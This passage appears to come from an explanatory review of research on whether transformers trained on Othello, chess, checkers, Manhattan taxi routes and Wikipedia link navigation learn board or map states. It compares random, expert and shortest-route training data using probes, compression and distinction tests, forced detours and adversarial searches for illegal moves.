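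The cutoff also complicates comparisons between random and expert data. A network trained on strong games may give legal but bad moves almost no probability, and the test then counts those moves as rejected. The network can therefore score lower on distinction recall even if it tracks the board perfectly.

Beckmann and colleagues raise a different objection, about what a compression failure means. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations correctly placed both routes at their shared intersection. They then changed only the destination for pairs of 12-move routes. As it moved from under five moves away to over 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still identified the correct intersection almost every time. The test therefore partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is. Teoh and colleagues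 changed the trips in their taxi evaluation to make errors more likely to reflect flaws in the network's map than limits in its long-range planning.

A compression failure shows that the network doesn't follow the rules consistently, but not whether it lacks a map or has one and loses track of its position on it.

### Forced detours

A detour test makes the network continue from moves it did not choose. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's turn, with a set probability at each step of a taxi ride, by a random legal turn or the legal turn it ranked lowest. Each replacement left a route to the destination within the length limit, and they counted how many rides the network completed validly.

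A network that passes the detour test can handle histories it would not have produced itself, which rules out many memorized routes. A shortcut can still go undetected if the detours rarely lead to a state where it fails. For example, random detours early in a game of 1,000-disc Connect-4 would never reveal a model that guesses moves without tracking the board.

When the network fails, the reason is often unclear. In Beckmann and colleagues' rerun with frequent lowest-ranked turns, 26% of rides ended in an illegal turn and 11% stopped in the wrong place. Single forced turns had little effect on how well the network tracked the car's position, but repeated ones left the car far from its destination late in the ride. About a third of the states in the detour test were like this, compared with only 0.4% in ordinary rides like those used for training. The frequency of detours matters too: *Toward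 Consistent World Models* replaces only 1% of turns, while the harshest version by Vafa and colleagues replaces 75%.

### Searching for an invalid prediction

Balogh and Jelasity search deliberately for failures of soundness. If W(s) is the set of valid next moves after sequence s, and m(s) is the move the network outputs, the network is sound when

m(s) is in W(s) for every valid s that has a valid continuation.

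The output depends on how the program turns probabilities into a move. Balogh and Jelasity usually take the most probable token at each step. Soundness doesn't require a probability cutoff, and a single counterexample disproves it.

To find a sequence of legal moves after which the network makes an illegal one, a program plays White against it. In the most effective strategy, the program tries each legal move and picks the one that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random games, this succeeded in 97% of games, while playing random moves succeeded in 67%. Choosing the move that the network considered least likely, as in the detour test, did about as well as random play in most cases. Testing with a weak adversary can therefore greatly underestimate how easily a network can be led to make illegal moves.

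An adversary can succeed often against a network that rarely makes errors in ordinary play. The network that failed in 97% of games against the adversary made legal moves 99.9% of the time on ordinary test games of the same kind as its training data. The adversary gets many chances per game and uses each one to try to cause an error. Wrongly predicting that the game is over also counts as a failure, and this accounted for about half of the network's failures.

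A network may be unsound even if the search finds no failures, because no search can cover every game. The network also chooses half of the moves, so it may steer play back towards positions like those in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this explains why networks trained on large collections of human or engine games seemed fairly sound. When they started games from random openings, the search found many more failures in the network trained on human games.

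### Learning from new data

All the tests so far examine a finished network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test what a network learns readily from a few new examples. If it has learned to represent the data in terms of states, it should generalize from one history to others that lead to the same state.

They assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled histories. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compare the resulting predictions on other histories. Two measures summarize the results:

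respecting state = chance that two histories get the same prediction, given that they lead to the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − chance that two histories get the same prediction, given that they lead to different states

Vafa and colleagues then rescale both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. A network that gives every history the same label scores well on the first measure and badly on the second.

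Shortcuts can interfere with these tests too. In random Othello games, two histories that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that ignored order would appear to recognize boards. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested Othello on 210 openings made from a single set of moves, where only the order determines the board. Researchers also test untrained networks, because a high score may not come from training. The untrained Othello transformer scored higher than the trained one on both measures, with 0.71 against 0.70 for respecting state and 0.84 against 0.62 for distinguishing it.

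The trained networks tended to treat different states as the same when those states had the same legal next moves. A network that did this in Connect-4 would treat all boards with no full column, 99.3% of the total, as the same state. Vafa and colleagues see this tendency as evidence that networks keep only as much of the state as they need to predict the next token. They also found that networks with better scores on the two measures did better at new tasks that depend on the Othello board, such as predicting which player has more discs.

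A poor score is weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent the state, because further training may just teach it to rely on whichever feature is easiest to use. Beckmann and colleagues found that their taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, but its activations still identify almost every individual intersection. They think the grouping helps, since a network that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

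## Random and purposeful sequences in Othello and taxi routes

The idea that models learn rules from random data and shortcuts from purposeful data comes mainly from two experiments, one on Othello games and the other on taxi routes through Manhattan. In both, networks trained on random sequences did far better on strict tests than networks trained on purposeful ones, but the random training sets were also much larger.

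### Two sets of Othello games

Li and colleagues took their championship games from two websites, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921, and trained on four fifths of them. Their random set had 20 million games for training, about 180 times as many as the championship training set, and about 3.8 million more for validation. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) and *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) instead give totals of 16 million random games and 132,921 championship games, which is the count from the larger website alone.

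The original paper describes the random games both as random legal moves and as a uniform sample of finished games. Neither method involves any strategy, but they differ slightly because a uniform sample of finished games would favor moves that leave more possible continuations.

The networks trained on the two sets had the same design, with eight layers and about 25 million weights. On held-out games, the championship network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game. This error rate was 0.01% for the random-game network and 93.29% for an untrained network.

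Probes for the board position showed a smaller gap. Li and colleagues' two-layer probe, applied to the best layer, misclassified 9.4% of squares in the championship network and 1.7% in the random-game network, or about six squares and one square per board. The same probe misclassified about 25% of squares in an untrained network, so both trained networks had learned something about the board. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in both trained networks. These probes were set up to distinguish black discs from white ones, whereas later work, which Joshi and colleagues recount, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

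To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences it had never seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. This tests new move sequences more than new board states, since many of the same boards can be reached from the other three openings by playing moves in a different order.

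### The same networks under stricter tests

Vafa and colleagues ran their own tests on the two trained networks. The rows on legal games give the share of games in the detour tests that stayed legal throughout.

| | Championship games | Random games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by the best two-layer probe | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
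| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Legal games, 1% replaced at random | 0.66 | 0.99 | |
| Legal games, 10% replaced at random | 0.05 | 0.97 | |
| Legal games, 50% replaced at random | 0.01 | 0.99 | |
| Legal games, 1% replaced by the lowest-ranked legal move | 0.70 | 0.98 | |
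| Legal games, 10% replaced by the lowest-ranked legal move | 0.01 | 0.99 | |
| Legal games, 50% replaced by the lowest-ranked legal move | 0.00 | 0.97 | |

The compression score of zero probably makes the championship network look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues tested it on boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these must be early positions, and many would be unusual in a championship.

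The 1% probability cutoff also puts the championship network at a disadvantage. The random-game network gives a typical legal move a probability of about 10%, whereas the championship network has to give weak but legal moves small probabilities. A slight difference between two histories can push such a move across the cutoff and make the pair fail.

The championship network still failed on detours, which don't involve a cutoff. If the program has a 1% chance of replacing each move, about 55% of 60-move games will contain no replacement. Since 66% to 70% of games stayed legal, only a quarter to a third of the games with a replaced move can have done so. At 10%, almost every game has a replaced move, and almost no games stayed legal.

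The perfect score without detours is surprising given the 5.17% error rate, since independent errors at that rate would leave only about 4% of games legal throughout. The network did better because it chose its own moves and so could stay in familiar positions. If it always played its top move from the opening position, every game without detours would also be identical, so the perfect score may mean very little.

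### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and dropoff points of real rides from early 2014. They generated routes between these points on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 directed streets, instead of using the routes the drivers took. Each sequence consists of the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions and an end token. The state combines the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million states.

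Researchers built three training sets of taxi routes. The first contained the shortest route for each ride. The second contained "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random delays to the streets. The third contained random walks, which started at a random intersection and took between 3 and 100 random steps, with the stopping point as the destination. They trained a small and a large network on each set and analyzed the one that predicted held-out routes better.

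| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights in the network analyzed | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Current intersection read by a linear probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
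| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well at ordinary tasks. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid for pairs of origin and destination they had never seen. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of these pairs. Detours then separated the random-walk network from the other two:

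| Turns replaced | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1%, at random | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 1%, lowest-ranked legal turn | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 10%, at random | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 10%, lowest-ranked legal turn | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 50%, at random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 50%, lowest-ranked legal turn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
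| 75%, at random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 75%, lowest-ranked legal turn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The first network seems to have been almost unable to recover from a replaced turn. Its training routes average 38 turns, so at a replacement rate of 1%, about 68% of rides would contain no replaced turn. The shares of valid rides, 0.69 and 0.66, are close to that figure, as they would be if a single replaced turn nearly always made a ride invalid.

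Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They generated 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections and traced each one on the real map. Wherever a network made an impossible turn, the program added a new street, choosing the endpoint that made the most later turns valid. In the main version, new streets could be no longer than half a mile, and each intersection could have only a few exits.

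Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and relabelled single turns at random, at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not randomly scattered.

The errors need not come from a wrong map, since Beckmann and colleagues trace them mainly to the network losing track of the car. The researchers also found that only 8.5% of the random-walk network's rides in this test contained an impossible turn, although 19% failed to reach the destination. The test pairs were harder than those in training, with a median distance of 32 moves compared with 9.

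### Why noisy routes helped so little

The origin and destination completely determine a shortest route, so for a network given both, the turns so far add only a count of how many there have been. The network could in principle compute the whole route at the start and then output it turn by turn, without tracking the car's position. After a forced turn, such a network would output directions for streets the car isn't on. The probe's 91% success at reading the current intersection doesn't rule out this strategy, because on an undisturbed ride the position also follows from the origin, the destination and the count.

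Vafa and colleagues added noise partly to break this link, but the noise was probably too mild. They made 50 altered versions of the map, each adding a random delay to every street. They drew each delay from a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equalled the street's length. If the lengths are in meters, a 100-meter street gained 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The average delay doubles the length of every street, which changes no routes, so only the deviations from the average matter, and these largely cancel over a whole trip. On a route of 38 such streets, the total would average 7,600 with a standard deviation of about 62, or less than 1%.

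Noise this small mostly changes which of several nearly tied routes is picked. Manhattan's grid has many such routes, and the noisy set has about ten times as many routes as the first set. This greatly increases history coverage, but turns away from the destination remain rare, as in the six-junction town where every trip went east or north.

On a random walk, the next turn can be any exit from the current intersection. A network that loses track of the car's position therefore predicts worse, whereas on shortest routes losing track hardly affects its predictions.

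### Why the random-walk network still fell short

The random-walk network had perfect distinction recall, but it failed the compression test for half of the states when Vafa and colleagues compared whole continuations after two routes to the same state. When they compared only the next turn, it scored 100%. Its predictions after the two routes evidently matched at first and diverged later.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network failed because it lost track of the car. After every move, they added the vector for the correct intersection to the network's activations. This raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides completed under heavy detours from 63% to 72%. Better tracking therefore corrects part of the failure, but much of it remains.

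The training data contains few positions that are both late in a ride and far from the destination, which helps explain why tracking fails. The destination of a random walk is the place where the walk stopped. After 60 moves a walk has at most 40 left, and a random walk that short seldom ends 20 moves from where it began. Only 0.1% of the positions in held-out walks were at least 60 moves into the ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, compared with 5.4% in rides between the harder test pairs. That 5.4% produced 57% of the impossible turns.

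Random walks can cover every intersection and street and still miss a combination of circumstances that matters later. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding rides with such combinations to the training data.

### Whether dataset size explains the gap

Soon after the Othello paper appeared, a forum user called gjm (2023) first guessed, in *Large language models learn to represent the world*, that the network trained on championship games was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. Vaniver replied that several sets of rules might fit expert play, because experts never play many of the legal moves.

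The post's author agreed that this was possible but thought it a poor explanation of the 5% error rate, because a network that had wrongly learned to forbid bad moves as well as illegal ones would still not rank an illegal move first. After noticing how much larger the random set was, gjm came to think that size explained most of the gap, and regretted that nobody had trained a network on a random set as small as the championship one.

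Another commenter pointed out that a network that has learned the rules perfectly can still predict an illegal move if it reconstructs the board incorrectly, because it is given only a list of moves, like someone playing blindfold. The same commenter doubted that a thousand grandmaster games would be enough to teach the rules of chess from scratch, since players rarely promote a pawn to a rook, bishop or knight instead of a queen.

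The small training set is a good explanation for the 5.17% error rate. The test games came from the same collection as the training games, so unfamiliar styles of play can't explain much of the error. The network had 25 million weights but at most about 7 million championship moves to learn from. Researchers who trained seven language models on Othello in 2025 also found that the models predicted single moves well when the training set was large. The collapse after detours is harder to attribute to size alone, because detours lead to positions that champions rarely reach, and more championship games would add few of them.

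Karvonen shared the suspicion about size and switched to chess because human games are plentiful, downloading 16 million of them. Balogh and Jelasity later trained chess networks on 500,000 random games and 500,000 high-quality ones, which is close to the comparison gjm wanted.

The taxi study provides better evidence than the Othello study about the effects of dataset and network size, because it has three training sets. The noisy routes contained 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, and the network trained on them had 17 times as many weights, but distinction recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and compression fell. The random walks contained less than three times as many tokens as the noisy routes, and the network was the same size, yet recall rose to 1.00. Vafa and colleagues also trained on the noisy routes five times and on the random walks only once, so the noisy-route network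 processed more tokens in total, 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion.

A threshold in the number of distinct routes could lie between 31 million and 91 million, but it would have to be remarkably sharp. The kind of route seems a much more likely explanation.

The number of weights matters even less. Beckmann and colleagues tested a random-walk network with 48 narrow layers and about 85 million weights, roughly as many as the shortest-route network has in its 12 wider layers. The random-walk network completed 77.5% of rides under heavy detours, while the shortest-route network completed none. It scored 0.52 on compression, compared with 0.10, and its activations reliably identified 99.7% of intersections, compared with 12.7%. It also completed more rides under heavy detours than the random-walk network with 1.5 billion weights, which completed 63%.

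Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained each of their networks on one million examples. Each example was a new four-by-four grid with new names for its 16 nodes, so a network had to infer the map from the sequence. One network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another was given a walk that visited every node once and learned to produce the shortest route between two nodes.

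The random-walk network predicted valid next steps 98.3% of the time on larger, five-by-five grids. The shortest-route network was perfect on its own task, but on five-by-five grids it solved only 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite one, which need four moves in the same direction. It also failed completely when the introductory walk was a different length than in training. Baumgartner and colleagues then trained the shortest-route network further on introductory walks of 10 to 50 random steps. Its accuracy on the five-by-five edge-to-edge routes rose to 78%, but it averaged only 42% across all routes on those grids.

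The two networks trained on the same number of examples, but the comparison differs in most other ways. The random-walk network learned from predicting all 120 steps of each walk, while the shortest-route network learned only from the answer, which averages four nodes. Writing a whole shortest route is also harder than naming a valid next step. The random-walk network also used a heuristic early in a walk, when it tended to reverse its last move, which is always valid on these grids. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11, and recovered to more than 96% after 30, apparently as it switched from this heuristic to using the map.

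The improvement from further training on random introductions is more informative, since the task stayed the same. But that network was also trained for 20 more passes, so the variety of the introductions may not explain all of the improvement.

### Where random sequences did worse

In checkers, training on random games seemed to work worse than training on human games, even with far more of them. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones, one character at a time. They had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first error in each game. The eight-layer network trained on human games produced 4,808 legal moves, or about 48 per game, while the one trained on random games produced about 100 in total. But linear probes recovered the board state almost equally well from both, with 87% of squares correct in the best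 layer, compared with 76% for a network with random weights.

The human-game result is weak evidence that the network learned the rules. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences, enough to go through the human games more than 2,600 times but the random games fewer than four times. After that many repetitions, a network may reproduce games it has memorized, and the test let it choose all the moves. A detour test would have been more informative. The random-game network's failure is more puzzling. Joshi and colleagues report that training on random games was less stable, so the failure may reflect a training problem more than a lack of information in the data.

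Purposeful routes did better than random ones in a fairer comparison, which used Wikipedia. Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, trained networks to reach a target passage by following links. To compare training routes, they used 200,000 passages for training and a separate 200,000 for testing. Each random route started at a random passage and followed random links. For the shortest-route data, they chose the start and target in the same way but replaced the walk between them with the shortest path. A third set used random walks backward from the target.

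The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the target within 100 steps. The column headings give the length of the random walk between the start and the target.

| Training routes | Forward walk, 5 steps | Forward walk, 20 steps | Backward walk, 5 steps | Backward walk, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, forward | 85.3 | 67.5 | 31.1 | 19.9 |
| Random, backward | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 87.3 |
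| Shortest | 86.7 | 84.6 | 74.3 | 28.4 |

In every column, the network trained on shortest routes navigated better than the one trained on forward random walks. The advantage was largest for distant targets on the forward test and for near targets on the backward test. The network trained on backward random walks almost never succeeded on the forward test. Many passages have no incoming links, so backward walks keep getting stuck at them and produce data that lack variety.

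This is consistent with the taxi results, because the Wikipedia networks didn't have to learn which moves were legal or keep track of where they were. At every step they received the text of the current passage and a list of its links, and they only had to choose the link that leads toward the target. A shortest route demonstrates this choice at every step, while a random walk often moves away from the target. Zaheer and colleagues still used random walks for the full graph of 38 million passages, because calculating shortest routes on it would have taken too long. Their best networks on that graph reached 96% of targets 5 steps away and 92% of those 20 steps away.

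The taxi network trained on random walks also takes indirect routes. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, Beckmann and colleagues found that its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest length. They identified a single direction in its activations that controls this behavior, and shifting the activations along it cut the average to 1.26 times. The share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 95% to 89%. The network had therefore learned enough about Manhattan to take fairly direct routes, even though it had trained only on random walks.

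## Random, human and engine games in chess

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* used 16 million human chess games from Lichess, an online chess site, about 120 times the number of championship Othello games. A dataset that large let Karvonen test the suspicion that the Othello network had done badly only because it had too little data.

### Sixteen million human games

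The two networks had 8 and 16 layers, with 25 million and 50 million weights, and learned to predict the next character of games in ordinary chess notation. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program. It wasn't repeating memorized games, since all 100 games in a sample of its play had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

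Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from the larger network's activations, compared with 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and tried to remove it from the represented board, subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations but leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were attempts to move the piece. Similar edits had worked poorly on the championship Othello network.

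Human games can therefore be enough for a network to learn to track the board and use that information in ordinary play. But when games began with 20 random moves, which led to unfamiliar positions, the larger network's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%.

Much of that drop had little to do with the network's chess ability. A probe for the players' ratings classified 99.4% of games with random openings as games between weak players, and the network apparently predicted weak players' moves. When Karvonen added the average difference between the activations in strong and weak players' games to the network's activations, the score rose to 43.2%.

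Karvonen trained no network on random chess games, so these results can't show whether random games would have worked better.

### Six training sets and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity made that comparison with 24 networks, one for each combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Each network had 86 million weights and was trained for three passes through its data. Three of the training sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games from a collection called Millionbase, 8 million games that Stockfish played as White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity removed games longer than 150 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player).

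Each network then played Black in 1,000 games, starting from openings of 10 half-moves taken from its training data. The five opponents played random legal moves, the network's highest-ranked legal moves, its lowest-ranked ones, moves meant to confuse a board probe, or moves found by searching for an illegal reply. As before, wrongly announcing the end of the game counted as a failure.

The table shows results for ordinary next-token training against the random opponent. Game length excludes the opening.

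| Training games | Legal moves on similar test games | All failures | Illegal move | False ending | Average half-moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 93 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 107 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 52 |
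| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50 |

The two types of failure don't add up to the total. The rest probably occur after half-move 150, where many of the networks break down.

### The same number of games

Neither type of data was clearly better when each set had 500,000 games. The network trained on random games failed more often overall, but it made an illegal move in fewer games. The search opponent made both networks fail in practically every game.

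The comparison is somewhat uneven. The network trained on random games had about 29% more moves in its training data, because random games are longer. Its opponent also moved at random, as both sides do in that data.

The networks trained on random games were the ones that repeatedly predicted endings too soon, even though every random game ends by the rules of chess, while about 94% of the Millionbase games end early, usually because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw. The limit on game length may explain these false endings. Random games tend to run long, and only those that finished within 150 half-moves entered the training set. Any training game still in progress at half-move 149 must therefore end on the next half-move, whatever the position. A network could learn from this that an ending becomes more likely as the number of half-moves rises.

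### Longer games mean more chances to fail

With the large training sets, the failure rate is 67% after training on random games and 11% after training on Lichess games, the reverse of what the Othello and taxi experiments would suggest. But about 42 of the 67 percentage points are in the unexplained remainder, and another 16 are false endings.

Longer games also give a network more chances to fail. Games against the network trained on Lichess lasted about 50 half-moves after the opening, and 89% of them ended without a failure, presumably when the network checkmated its random opponent. Training on random games doesn't teach a network to play for checkmate, so the games of a network trained that way lasted twice as long.

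The number of replies per illegal move is a rough measure that allows for this. The network trained on 10 million random games made one illegal move in about 570 replies, the Lichess network one in about 510, and the Stockfish network one in about 210. By this measure, training on random games worked as well as training on human games and better than training on engine games, although the random opponent again gave an advantage to the network trained on random games.

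The search opponent, by contrast, made the network trained on 10 million random games fail in 97% of games and the Lichess network in about 39%. Illegal moves alone accounted for 44.5 of the 97 percentage points, so false endings don't explain the gap between the two networks. A variant of the search that uses the total probability of all illegal replies raised the Lichess figure to 48% and made the Stockfish network fail in 64% of games.

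### Unfamiliar openings

Balogh and Jelasity used random openings of three lengths to test whether the Lichess network seemed sound because it steered games back towards familiar positions.

| Opening | Failures against the random opponent | Failures against the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 half-moves from Lichess games | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random half-moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random half-moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
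| 60 random half-moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The network doesn't follow the rules equally well from every position. How much of this is due to unfamiliarity is harder to judge, because the openings also became longer. Tests from 60 half-moves of human play would have separated the effects of unfamiliarity and length, but Balogh and Jelasity didn't run any.

Karvonen's result suggests one way a strange opening could lead a network to choose illegal moves. If the opening makes the network predict moves as though the players were beginners, it will probably spread its probability over more moves, since weak players' choices vary more. An illegal move could then rank first with a lower probability.

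None of this shows that training on random games produced a sounder network. Random openings are familiar to a network trained on random games, yet the search still made the network trained on 10 million such games fail 97% of the time. The Lichess network failed less often than that even after 60 random half-moves, though it was trained on about 17% more moves in total.

### The cost of spreading probability

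A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. A network trained on random games should give each one a probability of about 3%, so an illegal move that it mistakenly gives 4% becomes its top choice. If strong players choose one move 40% of the time in a position, the same mistake would not change the top choice of a network trained on their games. Networks trained on random games might therefore be at a disadvantage when they always play their top choice.

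The actual margin is somewhat wider because the networks output a move in two steps, first the square the piece leaves and then the square it goes to. If ten pieces can move and each has three destinations, the correct probability is 10% for each starting square and then 33% for each destination.

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games with two kinds of random sampling. One drew from the four most likely tokens at each step, and the other from the smallest group of tokens with a combined probability of 90%.

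| Training games | Opponent | Top choice | Four likeliest tokens | Likeliest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | Random moves | 67.3% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | Random moves | 10.7% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Random, 10 million | Network's own favorite moves | 17.2% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
| Lichess, 16 million | Network's own favorite moves | 28.7% | 62.3% | 50.7% |

Against random moves, sampling more than doubled the Lichess network's failures, but the network stayed well ahead. Choosing the top move therefore explains only part of the gap, though sampling still puts spread-out predictions at a disadvantage.

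When White played the network's own favorite moves, the order changed, and the Lichess network failed more often under all three methods. With the top choice, its failure rate was 29%, of which only 3 percentage points came from illegal moves and 21 came from false endings. Some of these false endings may imitate Lichess games, 70% of which end early, by resignation, agreement or lack of time.

### Training on every legal move

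Changing the training objective is a more direct way to remove the difference. Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks on all the legal moves, instead of only the move that came next. The target for the first token of a move gives equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece, and the target for the second does the same for every square that piece can reach. At the start of a game, eight pawns and two knights can move, so each of their squares gets 10%. Each piece has two possible destinations, which get 50% each.

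With this objective, the network can now learn that a bad move is legal even if no game includes it. In the terms used for the six-junction town, action coverage is complete at every position in the data, whether the games are random or human. The two kinds of games still differ in which positions occur and which sequences of moves lead to them.

The next table compares both objectives by the same rough measure as before, the number of replies per illegal move against the random opponent. A higher number is better.

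| Training games | Next move only | All legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 65 | 53 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 45 | 25 |
| Random, 2 million | 160 | 160 |
| Random, 10 million | 570 | 1,060 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 210 | 360 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 510 | 440 |

When all the networks learn from the full list of legal moves, random games give better results at both sizes. Ten million random games led to less than half as many illegal moves per reply as 16 million Lichess games. This is probably the study's best evidence that a broad range of positions helps by itself.

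This result is still evidence about play in positions like those in random games. The Lichess network gave all legal moves nearly equal probability, so its top choice was almost arbitrary and its moves no longer led towards human-like positions. Its opponent's moves didn't either. On ordinary Lichess games, the same network made about 2 illegal moves in 10,000, compared with 15 under next-token training. The improved search made the network trained on random games fail in 97% of games and the Lichess network in 95%.

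The objective also requires a program that has the rules built in and can list the legal moves during training. Such programs exist for chess but not for most of the processes that produce text.

### The limit at 150 half-moves

Under the new objective, total failure rates are a poor measure of how well the networks trained on large sets had learned the rules within 150 half-moves. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network's rate rose from 10.7% to 91.4%, even though its moves on ordinary games had become more reliable. Only about 17 of those 91 percentage points came from illegal moves or false endings. The network no longer played to win, so most games reached half-move 150, the length of the longest games in its training data, and it then failed almost at once. The same thing happened to the other networks trained on large sets with this objective.

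Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks do not use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. But the collapse could have a simpler cause. The networks used the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game receive no training. A network could track the board correctly up to that length and then fail because its input includes these untrained vectors.

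A rerun with the LLaMA design partly supports this explanation. LLaMA encodes the distance between tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. Some of these networks kept making legal moves after half-move 150, but they were still biased towards that length and were less sound overall. The search made the Lichess version with next-token training fail in 66% of games.

*Chess-World-Model* separates unfamiliar moves from unfamiliar lengths more cleanly. Its networks learned from 10 million human games to reconstruct the position after every move, including details such as castling rights. The largest ones, with about 35 to 43 million weights, were tested on three kinds of games:

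| Test games | Positions reproduced without any error |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95% to 99.99% |
| Random games cut to the lengths of human games | 96.6% to 99.0% |
| Random games at full length | 61% to about 80% |

The ranges cover four architectures. Training on human games was enough for these networks to update the board almost correctly in random games, at least when training supplied the correct board at every step. They still made at least 19 times as many errors on random games as on human games. Longer games reduced accuracy much more. The architecture that ranked second on shortened random games, at 98.7%, fell to last place on full-length ones, at 61%.

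### Whether the networks use the board

Supplying the correct board during training made little difference to the moves of Balogh and Jelasity's networks. They trained 12 of the 24 networks together with a linear probe on the last layer, hoping that better board tracking would reduce illegal moves. For the network trained on 10 million random games with the next-token objective, this raised the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces from 88% to practically 100%. The search still made the network fail in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% when it was trained without the probe.

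The effect was larger in the Lichess network when games began with 60 random half-moves. Failures against the random opponent fell from 49.5% to 34.3%, and against the search from 86.4% to 79.7%.

Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the board probe, and the direction that would improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the probe and the move prediction rely on separate parts of the activations.

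Perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves, because in a random game the correction to the move prediction mostly reflects which legal move happened to come next. There is no reason to expect that correction to line up with an error about the board. Joint training's failure to improve the moves is stronger evidence.

The two studies looked at different layers, which may explain why Karvonen's edits did change the moves. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, a middle layer gave the best result, with 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly more than the 41% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has presumably already used the board to choose its move, so the board information that remains there may be accurate but have no further effect.

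The errors suggest that the networks did not use the whole board. Networks trained on random games, and those trained on all the legal moves, made most of their errors on king moves. A king may not move to a square that any enemy piece attacks, so checking a king move requires looking at most of the board. For networks trained on large sets of human or engine games with the next-token objective, most errors were illegal pawn moves.

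### Legal moves on impossible boards

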